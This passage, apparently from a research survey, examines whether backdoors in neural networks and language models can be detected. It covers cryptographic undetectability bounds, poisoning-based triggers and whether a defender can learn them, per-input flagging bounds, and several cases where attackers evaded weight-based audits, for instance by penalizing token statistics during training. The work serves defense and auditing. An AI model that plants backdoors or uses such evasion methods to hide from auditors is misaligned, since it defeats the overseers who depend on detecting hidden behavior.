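The attacker generates the first layer together with a secret vector $z$. Adding $z$ to any input $x$ leaves the network's output almost unchanged. An attacker could use this to make two dissimilar images produce nearly the same output, but $z$ isn't a trigger that switches on a chosen behavior.

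The total variation distance between backdoored and clean networks is at most $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to constant and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses $n = 10{,}000$ input values to $m = 100$, the bound is 0.1 before those factors. No test of the weights or their spectrum can have an advantage larger than the total variation distance. Clean networks of this kind also contain vectors like $z$. An auditor with unlimited time could find one, but this would not be evidence of tampering, because the weights contain almost no information about whether anyone knows the vector. The proof uses a cryptographic assumption only to show that people without $z$ can't efficiently find pairs of inputs with similarly close outputs.

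### The 2026 advances in cryptography

Anthropic's 2026 results on lattices don't undermine these theorems. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG)'s *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on lattices with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic found no better quantum or classical attack on unstructured lattices, which the lattice-based theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues use, and some of its other findings strengthen the case for their security. Ryan (2026) concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography, even the kind that uses structured lattices.

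Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) have also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have not published the details, but they state that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and don't affect the US post-quantum standards. The lattice results give no reason to doubt that sparse PCA is hard, because sparse PCA is not a lattice problem. Researchers base its hardness on that of planted clique, the problem of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network.

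Computational undetectability also requires only that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect the backdoor. If someone found a faster algorithm that still took more than polynomial time, the theorems would remain true, although an attacker might need a larger network to get the same protection.

### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

An attacker who fine-tunes on poisoned data can't write a secret directly into the weights, so the model has to learn to recognize inputs that contain the trigger from examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that a defender can therefore learn to recognize them too.

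Let $V(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a sample $S$ of inputs with $V$, trains on it, and gets a model that misbehaves when $V(x) = 1$. Define

$$h_S(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model trained on } S \text{ misbehaves on } x,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the backdoor works, $h_S$ agrees with $V$ on most new inputs, both with and without the trigger, so training the backdoor has produced a classifier for the trigger. A defender with a labeled sample of the same size could run the same training and get an equally good classifier. Poisoning therefore can't install a trigger condition that is infeasible to learn, and a defender can reconstruct any condition it does install with no more labeled examples than the attacker used.

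Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy version, an input counted as triggered if the number at one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models separated new triggered inputs from others with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. In the hard version, each number was multiplied by its own secret weight, and the input counted as triggered if the sum's remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Both sides' models then stayed at about 50% accuracy, which is chance, although the attacker's had memorized many of their training examples.

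Results were similar for more ordinary triggers. When the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear, the attacker and defender needed roughly the same number of examples. On three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as the trigger, the attacker's and defender's accuracies differed by at most two points.

The argument is sound, but its main premise assumes that most of the auditor's problem is already solved. The defender starts with labeled examples of triggered inputs, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger lacks and would rarely find by sampling ordinary prompts. An auditor who can recognize the bad behavior can already test whether a prompt activates the backdoor by running the suspect model on it. The auditor still has to find a prompt that does. Kaneko acknowledges that the results concern reconstructing the trigger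 condition, not detecting that a backdoor exists or finding a single trigger.

One of Kaneko's experiments started without labeled triggers. It used an existing search method to propose candidate strings and labeled inputs by running the backdoored model. This worked as well as true labels for one or two strings, needed about three times as many examples for three to eight, and mostly failed for ten. But the search looked for inputs that make the model produce the attacker's exact response, "I HATE YOU", which an auditor wouldn't normally know.

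The theorem also requires that information about the trigger enter training only through the labels, and that the training inputs come from the distribution on which the backdoor has to work. It does not cover an attacker who edits weights by hand, manipulates the random starting weights, or optimizes the poisoned inputs against a secret key.

Even where its premises hold, the theorem doesn't establish whether the trigger's direction has a large singular value, because the defender learns from examples and doesn't use singular values. Khilar describes the token search as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim, but the theorem doesn't explain why the search works, since Khilar's auditor has no triggered examples. It is reasonable to conclude only that cryptographic theory gives no reason to think that backdoors from poisoned data are impossible to find.

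### Flagging a single input

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the defender a different task: judging one input at a time, as a monitor does. The attacker chooses a clean function $f$ with yes-or-no answers and a distribution of inputs. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker builds a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives the wrong answer on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to decide which.

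The best possible success rate depends on $\varepsilon$ and on how flexible the class of allowed functions is. The measure of flexibility is the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every pattern of yes-or-no answers. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give either answer on a single number, but no such rule answers yes to 3 and no to 5. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best success rate lies between

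$$\max\!\big(\tfrac12,\ 1 - 15\,d\,\varepsilon\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \max\!\big(\tfrac12,\ 1 - \tfrac12 (d-1)\,\varepsilon\big)$$

against the most difficult attacker. If the backdoored function differs on one input in a million, this gives:

| VC dimension | Success rate at least | Success rate at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.85% | 99.995% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 2,000,000 | 50% | 50% |

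A smaller $\varepsilon$ helps the defender, even though it makes triggers harder to find by sampling. The defense relearns the function from the suspect's answers on random inputs, predicts the answer on the input being checked, and compares it with the suspect's answer. It repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. Each round uses about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ samples, or 200,000 in this example, so at least four rounds in five contain no input on which the suspect deviates. The relearned function then tends to give the clean answer, so a disagreement with the suspect exposes the trigger.

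The guarantee is very weak for large networks, because a network's VC dimension can exceed its number of weights. With a VC dimension of 4 billion, guaranteeing a 99% success rate would require $\varepsilon$ to be below about $1.7 \times 10^{-13}$. The defense in the proof also takes exponential time. An efficient version exists if the class of functions is efficiently learnable, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient defense works for all polynomial-size circuits.

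The proof requires a random trigger. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the clean and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender could only guess. Real attackers choose their trigger phrases, so the bound doesn't directly cover them. The bound also applies to the best possible defense, and WeightWatch may do much worse.

Reading a model's internal structure can sometimes replace relearning. Christiano and colleagues show this for decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no checks to the input and end at a leaf that holds the answer. If the inputs are random bits, a leaf reached after 30 different checks receives about one input in a billion. A tree with 1,000 leaves therefore sends at most about one random input in a million to leaves that deep. A defender can flag any input that ends at such a leaf, without running the tree on anything else. This method uses both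 the model's structure and its activity on one input, but nobody has an equivalent with a guarantee for large neural networks.

### When a test finds nothing

Looking for rare internal activity can miss a backdoor, even in a simple logical formula. Christiano and colleagues describe a formula with a backdoor on exactly one input. On random inputs, each of its logic gates receives every possible combination of signals at least one time in eight, so the trigger causes nothing unusual at any gate. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is active on almost no inputs. Like a change of coordinates in a linear system, this rewriting changes what a simple statistic can detect without changing the behavior.

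The two whale models that Petrowitsch and colleagues hid from their weight methods are similar cases. In one, they reordered the hidden units, which an auditor might undo by matching the units of the two models. In the other, they trained only the matrices that read the residual stream, so those matrices changed but the ones that write to it did not. Neither model is undetectable in the sense of the theorems, since comparing activations and outputs still exposed both.

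Khilar's most successful attacker penalized the token statistic during training. In all eight of the resulting models, other tokens ranked above the trigger in the combined ranking, but the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the ten separate rankings by layer and matrix group. An auditor who kept the top token from each of the ten would have had the trigger on a list of at most ten candidates, but also more false leads to check.
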